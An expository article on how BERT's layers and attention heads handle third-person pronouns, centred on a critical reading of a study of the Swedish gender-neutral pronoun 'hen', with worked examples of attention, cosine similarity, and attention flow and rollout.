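# How BERT's layers group third-person pronouns, and which attention heads link pronouns to what they refer to

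## Pronouns, layers and attention heads: the background

BERT is a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). It turns each word of a text into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the standard version, and then recomputes that vector twelve times, each time mixing in information from the other words. Far larger models now outperform it, but BERT is small enough to study in detail. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of it.

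Some of this work concerns pronouns. A word like *she* has little meaning of its own, so a reader needs to know what sort of word it is and whom it stands for. Researchers have looked for traces of both inside BERT. They have compared the vectors of different pronouns and searched the model's attention heads, which pass information between words, for any that connect a pronoun to the person mentioned earlier.

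### Coreference, and three Swedish pronouns

Writers often refer to the same person several times in different words. In an example passage from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), *Victoria Chen*, *her*, *the 38-year-old* and *she* all refer to one company executive. This relation between expressions is called coreference. The earlier expression that a pronoun refers back to is its antecedent, and finding it is called pronoun resolution.

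Grammar often determines what a pronoun refers to, because a pronoun generally agrees with its antecedent in number, person and gender. After *Maryam has a theorem*, *she* has to mean Maryam and *it* has to mean the theorem. But agreement doesn't help with a sentence from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Councilmen and demonstrators are both plural, so *they* could refer to either. Readers choose the councilmen, apparently because they know why a council might refuse a permit. If *advocated* replaces *feared*, readers choose the demonstrators.

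Pairs like this later became a test for AI systems. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the test's history. A rule such as "take the nearest noun" gets exactly one sentence of each pair right, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. No system did much better than that in a 2016 competition. In 2018, systems built on BERT did no better on a related benchmark than always giving the most common answer, but by November 2019 the best system reached 90.1% on a standard set of 273 sentences. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving the sentences does not prove commonsense reasoning. Scores also don't show where in a network the antecedent is found, so researchers began examining the networks' internals.

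Swedish has two old third-person singular pronouns for people, *hon* (she) and *han* (he), and a newer gender-neutral one, *hen*. Speakers use *hen* for non-binary people and for anyone whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. New pronouns rarely catch on. *Beyond She and He* (Jäggi, Gygax and colleagues, 2025) explains that linguists count pronouns as a closed class, a set of grammatical words that gains new members much less readily than nouns or verbs do. *Hen* is an exception. Swedish linguists were discussing it in the 1960s, a children's book brought it to wide attention in 2012, and the Swedish Academy Glossary added it in 2015. It was contentious at first. In 2012, one of the country's largest newspapers adopted a policy against using it in news reports, according to *Introducing a gender-neutral pronoun in a natural gender language*. A model trained on written Swedish has therefore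 probably seen *hon* and *han* far more often than *hen*.

Swedish readers have little difficulty with the gender-neutral pronoun *hen*. In *Are New Gender-Neutral Pronouns Difficult to Process in Reading?* (2020), Vergoossen, Pärnamets and colleagues tracked the eyes of 120 Swedish readers as they read pairs of sentences. In one pair, for instance, a carpenter signs a contract, and *han* (he) or *hen* then looks forward to a new job. Readers spent 43 milliseconds longer on the words just after *hen* than on those after *hon* (she) or *han*, which is less than 1% of the average reading time for a pair. They did not spend longer on the pronoun or on rereading the noun. Brandl, Cui and Søgaard later ran sentence pairs from this experiment through BERT in *How Conservative are Language Models?* (2022).

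### From word pieces to contextual embeddings

Most of this research uses BERT-base, which has 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer and about 110 million parameters. BERT first splits a text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is one piece, while a rarer one such as *flightless* splits into *flight* and *less*. BERT also adds a special marker at the start of the text and another at the end of each segment.

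Every piece then receives a starting embedding, which is the sum of three learned vectors. One represents the piece, one its position in the text, and one whether it belongs to the first or second segment. Other words have not yet influenced this embedding, so in Winograd's sentence, *they* has the same starting embedding whether the next word is *feared* or *advocated*.

A layer changes the vectors in two steps. Attention first updates each word's vector using information from the others. A small feed-forward network then processes the vector at each position separately, so information about the councilmen can reach the vector for *they* only through attention.

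Each step adds its result to the incoming vector $x$ and normalises the sum, giving LayerNorm($x$ + Sublayer($x$)). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, the Transformer, which has a residual connection around each step. The vector for *hen* halfway up the network is something like a running total. It still contains a contribution from the starting embedding, rescaled several times, along with whatever the layers have added. If *hen* and *han* look more alike at layer 6 than at layer 1, this could be because of what the layers added to each word, or because the difference between their starting embeddings has faded.

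A contextual embedding is the vector for one word in one sentence at one layer. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) shows how much context can affect this vector. For any word a user chose, their program collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing it and plotted the word's vectors. The vectors for *die* formed separate clusters for three meanings of the word, although the word piece was the same each time.

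### Training by filling gaps

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 3.3 billion words of English from books and Wikipedia. In the main task, the model had to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the word pieces from the text on both sides. Usually a mask symbol replaced the chosen piece, so *my dog is hairy* became *my dog is [MASK]*. In 10% of cases a random word replaced it (*my dog is apple*), and in another 10% the original stayed. Nothing in the input marks which visible words have been replaced, so the model has to maintain a usable vector for every position. A second task was to predict whether one passage followed another in the source, which was true half of the time.

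This training doesn't mark antecedents, but it still rewards finding them to some extent. In the text *The queen signed the contract. ___ looked forward to the new job.*, a model can work out from the second sentence alone that the gap is likely to hold a pronoun or a name. To prefer *she* to *he*, it also needs information from the word *queen*. The task rewards both predictions, but a model could do fairly well with only the first.

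### What one attention head computes

Each head multiplies every word's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. For word $i$, the head compares the query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each word $j$, including word $i$ itself, and turns the results into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$. Its output $o_i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})} \qquad o_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

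The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 for each word. $d_k$ is the number of components in each key vector, 64 in BERT-base. Vaswani and colleagues divide the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of vectors with many components tend to be large, and large scores would put nearly all the weight on one word and leave almost no gradient for training.

Suppose that, leaving out the rest of the sentence, the query of *they* in some head has a score of 2 with *councilmen*, 1 with *demonstrators* and 0 with *permit* after the division. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for *they* is therefore 0.67 times the value vector of *councilmen*, plus 0.24 times that of *demonstrators*, plus 0.09 times that of *permit*.

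The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0. Because the weights must add up to 1, a head has to assign them even when a sentence contains nothing of the kind it usually connects. Each weight sets a value vector's share of the mixture, but a large share of a very short value vector may add almost nothing to the word's new vector.

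The 12 heads of a layer work in parallel, each with its own matrices. Each head outputs 64 numbers for a word, and the layer joins the 12 outputs end to end to make 768 numbers again. One more learned matrix mixes these numbers, and the residual connection adds the result to the word's vector. With 12 layers of 12 heads, the model has 144 heads. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) label the heads by layer and then by number, so head 5-4, the one they single out for coreference, is head 4 of layer 5.

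A head label such as 5-4 applies to only one trained model. Swedish, Danish and English BERT share a design, but their developers trained them separately on different text, and Brandl and colleagues used a different model for each language. The order of heads within a layer is also arbitrary, because swapping two heads, along with the matching parts of the blending matrix, does not change the layer's output. There is therefore no reason to expect head 5-4 in a Swedish model to do the same thing as head 5-4 in an English one.

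The models also differ in quality. The Swedish one in the pronoun study came from the Swedish Public Employment Service. Malmsten, Börjeson and Haffenden (2020), in *Playing with Words at the National Library of Sweden*, compared it with their own Swedish BERT, trained on much more text with a vocabulary of about 50,000 pieces. On a test of recognising names and similar expressions, where 1 is a perfect score, their model scored 0.927, Google's multilingual BERT 0.906 and the Employment Service's model 0.876. A weak result for *hen* in the Employment Service's model might therefore be due as much to that model as to BERT in general.

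### Cosine similarity

To compare two vectors, one can multiply them number by number and add up the products. This is the dot product, and it is large when the two vectors have large numbers in the same places. As Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, points out, it also depends on how long the vectors are. Cosine similarity removes that effect by dividing by both lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

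The dot product of the vectors (1,2) and (2,1) is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4. Each vector has length √5, because 1² + 2² = 5, so the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. Doubling the first vector to (2,4) doubles the dot product but leaves the cosine at 0.8. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, vectors at right angles 0, and opposite vectors −1. The same arithmetic applies to BERT's vectors of 768 numbers. Deciding what counts as a high cosine is harder, so researchers usually also measure a baseline word with no expected relation to the words they are studying.

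### Resemblance and resolution

Two questions about pronouns in BERT are easily confused. The first, about word class, is whether the vectors for *hon*, *han* and *hen* resemble each other more than they resemble an unrelated noun. The three words fit the same places in a sentence, so a model trained to fill gaps is likely to give them similar vectors, whoever they refer to. The second, about resolution, is whether the model links a particular pronoun in a particular sentence to its antecedent.

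Being a pronoun and having an antecedent are separate properties. The *it* of *it is raining* is a pronoun with no antecedent, whereas *the 38-year-old* in the passage about Victoria Chen has an antecedent but is not a pronoun. Nouns can likewise be related without being similar. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of *coffee* and *cup*, which are closely related through the act of drinking coffee but are not similar things. *Han* and *hen* are similar words, while *hen* and *the carpenter* are related only in a text where one refers to the other.

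A model could group third-person pronouns without linking them to their antecedents, and vice versa. If it gave every third-person pronoun the same vector in every sentence, the pronouns would form a perfect group, with a cosine similarity of 1. But the vector for *they* would be identical in both versions of Winograd's sentence, so it could not distinguish the councilmen from the demonstrators. A model could also resolve *hon* and *hen* without grouping them, if one of its heads always gave most of a pronoun's attention weight to the right antecedent while the two pronouns began with very different embeddings and stayed far apart. Resolution might even make pronouns' vectors less similar, if one took on information about a queen and the other about a carpenter.

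Brandl and colleagues measured resemblance, and described what they found as in line with earlier work on attention heads that resolve pronouns.

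## The Swedish study: three pronouns and the word for book

Brandl and colleagues asked whether language models process gender-neutral pronouns as well as Swedish readers do. Most of their paper measures difficulty, using how improbable a sentence with *hen* is under a model and how often a program misidentifies the referent of *they* or *xe*. The comparison of pronoun vectors takes up one paragraph and one figure. They added it after finding that the model's attention between pronoun and noun gave different results in the first layer than in the later ones.

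### The sentences

The Swedish sentences come from the eye-tracking experiment by Vergoossen and colleagues. The researchers presented it as a memory study, and each reader saw 48 sentence pairs mixed with 40 filler pairs. The first sentence of a pair opened with a noun for a person. Half of these nouns were gendered, either by definition (*king*, *sister*) or by stereotype (*carpenter*, *nurse*), and the other half were neutral. The second sentence opened with *hen* or with a gendered pronoun, which matched the noun's gender if the noun was gendered.

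Readers slowed down on the three words after *hen*, so Brandl and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say the experiment found the pronoun no harder to process. The experimenters had expected *hen* to be easiest after a neutral noun, but readers spent about 720 milliseconds on those three words when it referred to a neutral noun and 680 when it referred to a gendered one. Readers answered 93% of the comprehension questions correctly, whichever pronoun they had read, and those who rarely met *hen* in daily life slowed down no more than the others. They were students with a mostly favourable view of the word, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who dislike it.

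The pairs were also easy because, as Vergoossen and colleagues point out, the pronoun referred unambiguously to the noun. It had no other possible referent, unlike "they" in Winograd's sentence, which could refer to the councilmen or the demonstrators. A model that linked every pronoun to the first person mentioned would make no mistakes on these pairs, so they can't show whether a model such as BERT chooses correctly between candidates.

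Brandl and colleagues ran 384 of these pairs through a version of the Swedish BERT that ignores capitalization. They also translated the pairs into English and Danish with Google Translate and corrected the output by hand. They tested the gender-neutral pronouns singular *they* and the newer *xe* in English, and the corresponding *de* and *høn* in Danish.

### *Hen* moves towards *hon* and *han*

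The study took the vectors for all the Swedish pronouns and the noun *bok* (book) from each of BERT's 12 layers and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. *Bok* was needed as a baseline because BERT's vectors tend to point in similar directions whatever the words are, a tendency called anisotropy.

In layer 1, *hen* was about as far from *hon* and *han* as *bok* was. In layers 6 and 12, the vectors generally looked more alike, and *hen* had moved close to the other two pronouns. Brandl and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned something relevant about *hen*, even though the word was probably rare in its training text.

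The evidence for this is a figure, and the text of the paper gives no cosine values, measure of their variation or statistical test. The researchers took vectors from all 12 layers but describe only layers 1, 6 and 12, so their account shows only that the change happened after layer 1 and by layer 6. The caption calls *hen* in layer 1 an outsider "similar to *bok*", which could mean that *hen* stood apart from the pronouns just as *bok* did, or that the vectors of *hen* and *bok* resembled each other. Only the first reading has to be true for the claim that *hen* later joined the group.

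A bigger gap is that Brandl and colleagues do not say which sentences the vectors came from, and the figure's meaning depends on this. The eye-tracking pairs cannot have supplied all the vectors unchanged, because the second sentence always opened with *hon*, *han* or *hen*, never with *jag* (I) or *vi* (we).

The study may have given BERT each word alone. The input would then contain only that word and BERT's two special markers. If *hen* still moved towards *hon* and *han*, the model must have been treating them as the same sort of word, because there was no antecedent for it to link them to.

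Or they may have put the different pronouns into the same sentence pairs. An antecedent would then have been available, but the growing similarity could have a simpler explanation. *Hen* and *han* would have had identical neighbours, and every layer would have mixed information from those neighbours into both vectors. The vectors could have become more alike without the model linking either pronoun to the 70-year-old or the carpenter. A third possibility is that the vectors came from ordinary text, with each pronoun in its own sentences. A rise in similarity would then be more impressive, since shared neighbours could not explain it, but it still wouldn't show that the model had found any antecedents.

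### Tracing attention back to the words

The study also measures the connection between pronoun and noun. Raw attention weights are a poor guide to this beyond the first layer. By layer 6, the vector at the position of *carpenter* already contains information from the rest of the text, so a head that attends to that position may be picking up information from other words. Brandl and colleagues therefore used attention flow, which estimates how much of each input word could have reached a given vector through all the layers in between. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced this method along with attention rollout, which estimates the same quantity.

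An example with three words, *carpenter*, *signed* and *hen*, and two layers shows how they work. The weights here are invented. Each row belongs to the word whose vector the layer is updating, and each column to a word it draws on, in the order *carpenter*, *signed*, *hen*:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

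The bottom row of $W_2$, for instance, means that in layer 2 *hen* gives 0.6 of its attention to the position of *carpenter*. For simplicity, Abnar and Zuidema average the weights of all the heads in a layer.

These matrices leave out the residual connection. To include it, Abnar and Zuidema write the step as $V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l$, or $(W + I)V_l$, where $V_l$ holds the vectors at layer $l$. $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so adding it strengthens each word's link to itself. Each row then adds up to 2, and halving everything brings the total back to 1, which gives $A = 0.5W + 0.5I$:

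$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.1 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose we want to know how much of the input word *carpenter* has reached the vector of *hen* after layer 2. Three routes lead back from *hen* to *carpenter*, one through each position in layer 1. The bottom row of $A_2$ gives the weights of the first step (0.3, 0.1 and 0.6), and the first column of $A_1$ gives the weights of the second (0.6, 0.1 and 0.1).

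Rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a link. It multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the routes:

$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.25$$

The same calculation gives 0.26 for *signed* and 0.49 for *hen* itself, so the three results add up to 1. For a whole network, rollout multiplies the matrices of successive layers.

Flow treats each weight as a capacity. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest link allows, so the three routes carry 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, a total of 0.5. The total is also 0.5 for *signed* and 0.9 for *hen*. These add up to 1.9 because the method calculates each input word's maximum separately, with the network's full capacity available each time. With more layers, different routes can share a link, and adding their minimums would exceed its capacity. A maximum-flow algorithm finds the largest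 total that stays within every link's capacity.

Rollout therefore estimates a share, while flow estimates the most that could get through. Both use only attention weights. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), which extends the flow method to other kinds of Transformer, notes that flow ignores the feed-forward networks and that its absolute values have no meaning across different model architectures. Computing flow from the average of a layer's heads can also hide the kind of specialised head that other researchers have looked for. If one head in a layer of 12 gave 0.9 of a pronoun's attention to its antecedent and the other 11 gave it none, the average would be only 0.075.

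### How well flow tracks importance

Abnar and Zuidema tested whether the methods identify words that affect a model's predictions. They trained a small six-layer Transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After *the key to the cabinets*, the verb should be singular to agree with *key*, and *cabinets* is a distraction. The model was right 96% of the time. For 2,000 test sentences, they then replaced each word in turn with a symbol for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They compared these changes with attention from the position the model used for its answer.

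| Average rank correlation with importance | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Raw attention correlated well with importance only in the first layer, where the vectors have not yet mixed, while flow reached about 0.7 by layer 3. A second measure of importance, the sensitivity of the answer to small changes in each input, showed a similar pattern with lower correlations. In the last layer, these were 0.61 for flow, 0.54 for rollout and 0.46 for raw attention.

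The results were much weaker for a smaller relative of BERT that had been trained on English and then trained further to classify the sentiment of sentences. Using 100 sentences and the second measure, Abnar and Zuidema found last-layer correlations of 0.14 for flow, 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, each with a standard deviation of about 0.2 across sentences. That model is closer to Swedish BERT than the six-layer one is, so the 0.7 shouldn't be applied to the pronoun study.

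Abnar and Zuidema also applied flow to pronouns, though in only two sentences. They hid the pronoun in *The author talked to Sara about ___ book* and *Mary convinced John of ___ love*, and compared the probabilities BERT gave to *his* and *her*. In the first sentence, BERT gave *his* the higher probability. Rollout and flow matched this prediction, connecting the gap more strongly to *author* than to *Sara*, but raw attention varied from layer to layer and ended up not matching it. In the second sentence, BERT gave *her* the higher probability, and only flow connected the gap more strongly to *Mary* than to *John*.

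Either pronoun makes sense in both sentences, so there is no correct antecedent. The examples compare attention with the model's own preference. BERT was also filling a gap here, whereas in the Swedish sentences it had to interpret a pronoun, *hen*, that was already there.

A theoretical argument also supports flow. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides what a group earns according to how much each member adds, on average, to the others. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that flow values divide the total flow among the words of one layer in this way, while raw attention weights and rollout cannot be Shapley values outside trivial cases. They add that total flow reflects how confident a model is, not whether it is right, so their proof gives no reason to think that a large flow between *hen* and *carpenter* means the model resolved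 the pronoun correctly.

### Flow and perplexity in three languages

Brandl and colleagues computed the flow between pronoun and noun from layers 1, 6 and 12, and checked whether it was higher in sentence pairs with higher perplexity, which they used as a stand-in for processing difficulty. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model, averaged over its words. A model that split its probability evenly between ten words at every position would have a perplexity of 10.

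They set the perplexity of the pairs with gendered pronouns to 1 in each language, since perplexities from different languages are not comparable. The last three columns give the rank correlation between flow and perplexity:

| Pronoun | Relative perplexity | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish *hon/han* | 1 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Swedish *hen* | 1.80 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
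| English *she/he* | 1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| English *they* | 1.49 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| English *xe* | 2.37 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Danish *hun/han* | 1 | −0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Danish *de* | 1.21 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Danish *høn* | 3.35 | −0.10 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

In Swedish, the correlation for *hen* was not statistically detectable in layer 1 but rose to a strong 0.72. The researchers concluded that something develops across the layers, more strongly for *hen* than for *hon* and *han*. This change led them to compare the pronouns' vectors. However, they report no test of the modest gap between 0.72 and 0.65. The Danish correlations are weak throughout, even though *høn* raised perplexity far more than *hen* did.

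Oddly, the values for layers 6 and 12 are identical to two decimal places for seven of the eight pronoun sets, and differ by 0.01 for *høn*. Six more layers of processing apparently made no difference to how flow ranked the sentences. Brandl and colleagues don't discuss this, so the explanation that follows is an inference from how flow works.

Everything that arrives at an input word has to come through the links into that word in the first layer. In the three-word example, the links into *carpenter* have capacities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, so no more than 0.8 can ever reach it, however many layers lie above. If layers 3 and 4 have the same weights as layer 2, the flow between *carpenter* and each possible starting position is as follows:

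| Starting position | From layer 1 | From layer 2 | From layer 3 | From layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *carpenter* | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *signed* | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| *hen* | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

By layer 4, the flow to *carpenter* is 0.8 regardless of the starting word, because it depends only on the total attention *carpenter* receives from all three words in layer 1. So the flow is the same from *hen*, which refers to the carpenter, as from *signed*.

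Real sentences have more words and changing weights, so the example doesn't prove that the same thing happened in Swedish BERT. Flow also has a second limit: the links leaving any starting position add up to 1, so no flow can exceed 1. But the published numbers are consistent with the example. In Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer model, the correlation between flow and importance stopped rising at layer 3, while the correlation for rollout, which has no such ceiling, kept rising.

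If this is right, the rise from 0.09 to 0.72 needs a different interpretation. Flow from layer 1 uses only the link between the noun and the pronoun. At the ceiling, flow from layer 6 or 12 is the sum of all the first-layer links into one of the two words. Brandl and colleagues write of flow "assigned to the pronoun with respect to the entity", which suggests that this word was the pronoun. The later correlations would mean that sentence pairs were more improbable when the pronoun received more attention from the whole text in layer 1. They would not show whether a link between *hen* and its antecedent forms in the middle of the network. Comparing each pair's flow from layer 6 with the sum of its first-layer links would test this.

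### A rare word in familiar company

The vectors suggest that the model comes to treat *hen* much like *hon* and *han*. But the perplexities suggest that it has more trouble with gender-neutral pronouns, as they were significantly higher for these pronouns in every comparison. The 1.8-fold increase for *hen* is larger than it looks, because perplexity is an average over all the words and only one has changed. The pair about the 70-year-old has 11 words in Swedish, so with the usual definition of perplexity, a 1.8-fold increase makes the whole text about 640 times less probable ($1.8^{11}$).

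These two results are compatible. Perplexity depends on the probability BERT assigns to *hen* in a gap, and a model trained on text in which *hen* is rare is likely to assign a higher probability to *han* or *hon*. Brandl and colleagues suspect that the high perplexity comes from the scarcity of gender-neutral pronouns in the training text. The vectors represent *hen* once it is in the sentence, and a model could give the word a low probability but still process it as a pronoun. High perplexity on its own therefore doesn't show that the model fails to connect *hen* with its antecedent.

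It also doesn't show that the model has difficulty where people do. Neither perplexity nor attention flow correlated meaningfully with how long readers looked at the pronoun or went back to the noun. Eberle, Brandl and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, had found that flow does correlate with people's eye fixations when they read with a particular task in mind. Brandl and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation in their own study to sparse data, since they had eye movements for only those two words in each pair. They also left out the three words after *hen*, the only place where it had slowed readers down, so their result rules out a simple match between model and reader only on the pronoun and the noun.

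To test pronoun resolution directly, they switched to English and used a different program, NeuralCoref, which groups the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing. They ran it on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences that each contain a person identified by occupation, another participant and a pronoun that refers to one of them. These sentences do have a rival antecedent. NeuralCoref linked the pronoun to the right person in 42.92% of cases for *she*, 43.75% for *he* and 27.92% for *they*. For *xe* it scored 0%, and usually didn't assign the pronoun to any group.

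Each pronoun was tested in 240 sentences, so these percentages correspond to 103, 105 and 67 correct answers. The program did about equally well on *she* and *he* but much worse on *they*. This is good evidence that one widely available program handled gender-neutral pronouns badly. Swedish BERT is a different system trained on a different language, so the result isn't evidence about whether *hen* had joined the other pronouns only superficially. The researchers could not run the equivalent test on *hen* because no one had yet published a Swedish program for coreference.

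Replacing the original pronouns with *de* or *høn* barely lowered a Danish coreference program's F1 score, which combines the share of its links that are correct with the share of correct links it finds. The score was 0.64 with the original pronouns, 0.63 with *de* and 0.62 with *høn*. Brandl and colleagues suggest that the drop was small because the Danish test covers all kinds of coreference, not just pronouns.

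They also tried natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In Swedish, a multilingual version of BERT scored 71.91% with the original pronouns and 71.06% with *hen*, and a larger multilingual model, XLM-R, went from 78.79% to 78.58%. Replacing full stops with exclamation marks changed the scores by similar amounts. The exception was Danish *høn*, which lowered XLM-R's score by almost five percentage points. The researchers think most of these classifications don't depend much on individual pronouns, in which case a model could score well without resolving *hen*.

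### From similar vectors to attention heads

Brandl and colleagues write that the way *hen* approaches *hon* and *han* is in line with earlier findings. In that earlier work, some single attention heads were better at pronoun resolution than others, and middle and deeper layers gave more attention weight to links between words that refer to the same thing. Clark and colleagues, whom they cite, singled out head 5-4. This suggests that the layers in which *hen* joins the other pronouns are also the layers in which BERT links pronouns to the people they refer to.

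They offer this explanation in a few sentences and did not test it. They examined no individual heads in Swedish BERT. They say the effect is still visible in layer 12, even though the heads in question are in lower layers, because their flow values cover the whole network. This fits the correlations between flow and perplexity better than the cosine similarities, which compare vectors at one layer and do not use the attention graph. A simpler explanation for the similarity lasting until layer 12 is that residual connections carry earlier changes forward.

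The evidence from the vectors and the evidence from the heads support each other only if the two are connected by more than a similar depth. If linking a pronoun to its antecedent moves the vector for *hen* towards those for *hon* and *han*, it should move less in a text that mentions nobody *hen* could refer to, such as *Hen skulle få besök på kvällen* with the first sentence removed. Switching off the heads that make the link should also keep the vectors further apart. If *hen* moves just as close to *hon* and *han* in both cases, the model needs only to recognise *hen* as a pronoun to group it with them, without identifying its antecedent.

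## What a rise in cosine similarity can show

*Hen* and *han* can have a higher cosine similarity in one layer than in the layer before, even if the difference between their vectors has stayed the same. For example, (1,0) and (0,1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If a layer adds (3,3) to both, they become (4,3) and (3,4). Their dot product is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. But the difference between them is still (1,−1).

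The addition also reduces the differences between cosines. Two identical vectors have a cosine of 1 before and after it, so the gap between their cosine and this pair's shrinks from 1 to 0.04. A cosine of 0.6, or a gap of 0.1 between two cosines, can therefore mean different things in layers 1 and 6, depending on how much all the vectors in each layer have in common.

### How alike random words are

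*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this common part in English BERT-base by averaging the cosine similarity between randomly chosen words from different sentences. The average would be close to 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, but it was above 0 in every layer and generally higher in the upper ones. This anisotropy is why the Swedish study needed a baseline word.

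*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports the figures in the table for each layer of English BERT, based on 500,000 random pairs of word pieces from Wikipedia. The first row shows the average cosine. The other two rows concern a single dimension, one of the 768 numbers in each vector.

| English BERT | Starting embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
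|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of random pairs | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Share of the average due to one dimension | 16% | 54% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 88% | 69% |
| Agreement with the original cosines after removing it (*r*²) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

In English BERT, the average cosine similarity between unrelated words rises by 0.23 from layer 1 to layer 6. An equal rise between *hen* and *han* would show nothing specific to pronouns. Brandl and colleagues plotted uncorrected cosines and did not report an average for random pairs in Swedish BERT. The English figures can't be used instead, because the two models were trained separately.

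Ethayarajh also measured how much a word's vector varies with context, using words that appeared in at least five different contexts. A word's self-similarity is the average cosine between the vectors of its occurrences, which would be 1 if context made no difference. After a correction for anisotropy, self-similarity in BERT tended to fall from the lower layers to the upper ones. Words such as *the*, *of* and *to* had some of the lowest values in every layer, although they don't have many meanings. Ethayarajh concludes that the variety of contexts a word appears in matters more than its number of meanings. Pronouns also appear in very varied contexts, so the vectors for *han* may differ considerably between sentences, and a comparison of *hen* with *han* needs many sentences.

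The choice of sentences also matters. *Where exactly does contextualization in a PLM happen?* (Vijayakumar, Ostermann and colleagues, 2023) compared pairs of short sentences that used an ambiguous word in two senses, always as the second word. The similarity between the two occurrences fell to its lowest point at layer 9 and then rose. *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2024) did not find this pattern in longer sentences where the word's position varied. The curve for *hen* and *han* might also change with the type of sentence.

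### One dimension out of 768

A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, so it is possible to work out how much each dimension contributes:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{768} \frac{u_i v_i}{|u|\,|v|}$$

When Timkey and van Schijndel averaged these terms over their random pairs, one dimension accounted for 79% of the total in layer 6, or about 0.30 of the 0.38. The other 767 dimensions together contributed about 0.08, compared with about 0.07 in layer 1. Nearly all of the rise for random words between the two layers therefore comes from one dimension.

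In the middle and upper layers, this outlier dimension strongly affects which words look alike, rather than raising every cosine by a similar amount, which would leave the order of the pairs intact. Timkey and van Schijndel removed it and compared the new cosines with the old ones. The *r*², which would be 1 if the old values predicted the new ones perfectly, was 0.89 in layer 1, 0.34 in layer 6 and 0.05 in layer 11. *Hen* could therefore approach *han* mostly through that dimension. Anyone with the Swedish vectors could check this by recomputing the cosines without it.

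Much of the effect seems to come from word position. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, ran 20,000 sentences through English BERT-base and found that dimension 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of the vectors. Among the position embeddings, only the one for the first position in a text has an extreme value in that dimension. Luo and colleagues suggest that layer normalisation, which applies the same learned scaling to every word, spreads the extreme value to all the vectors, and that residual connections then carry it to higher layers.

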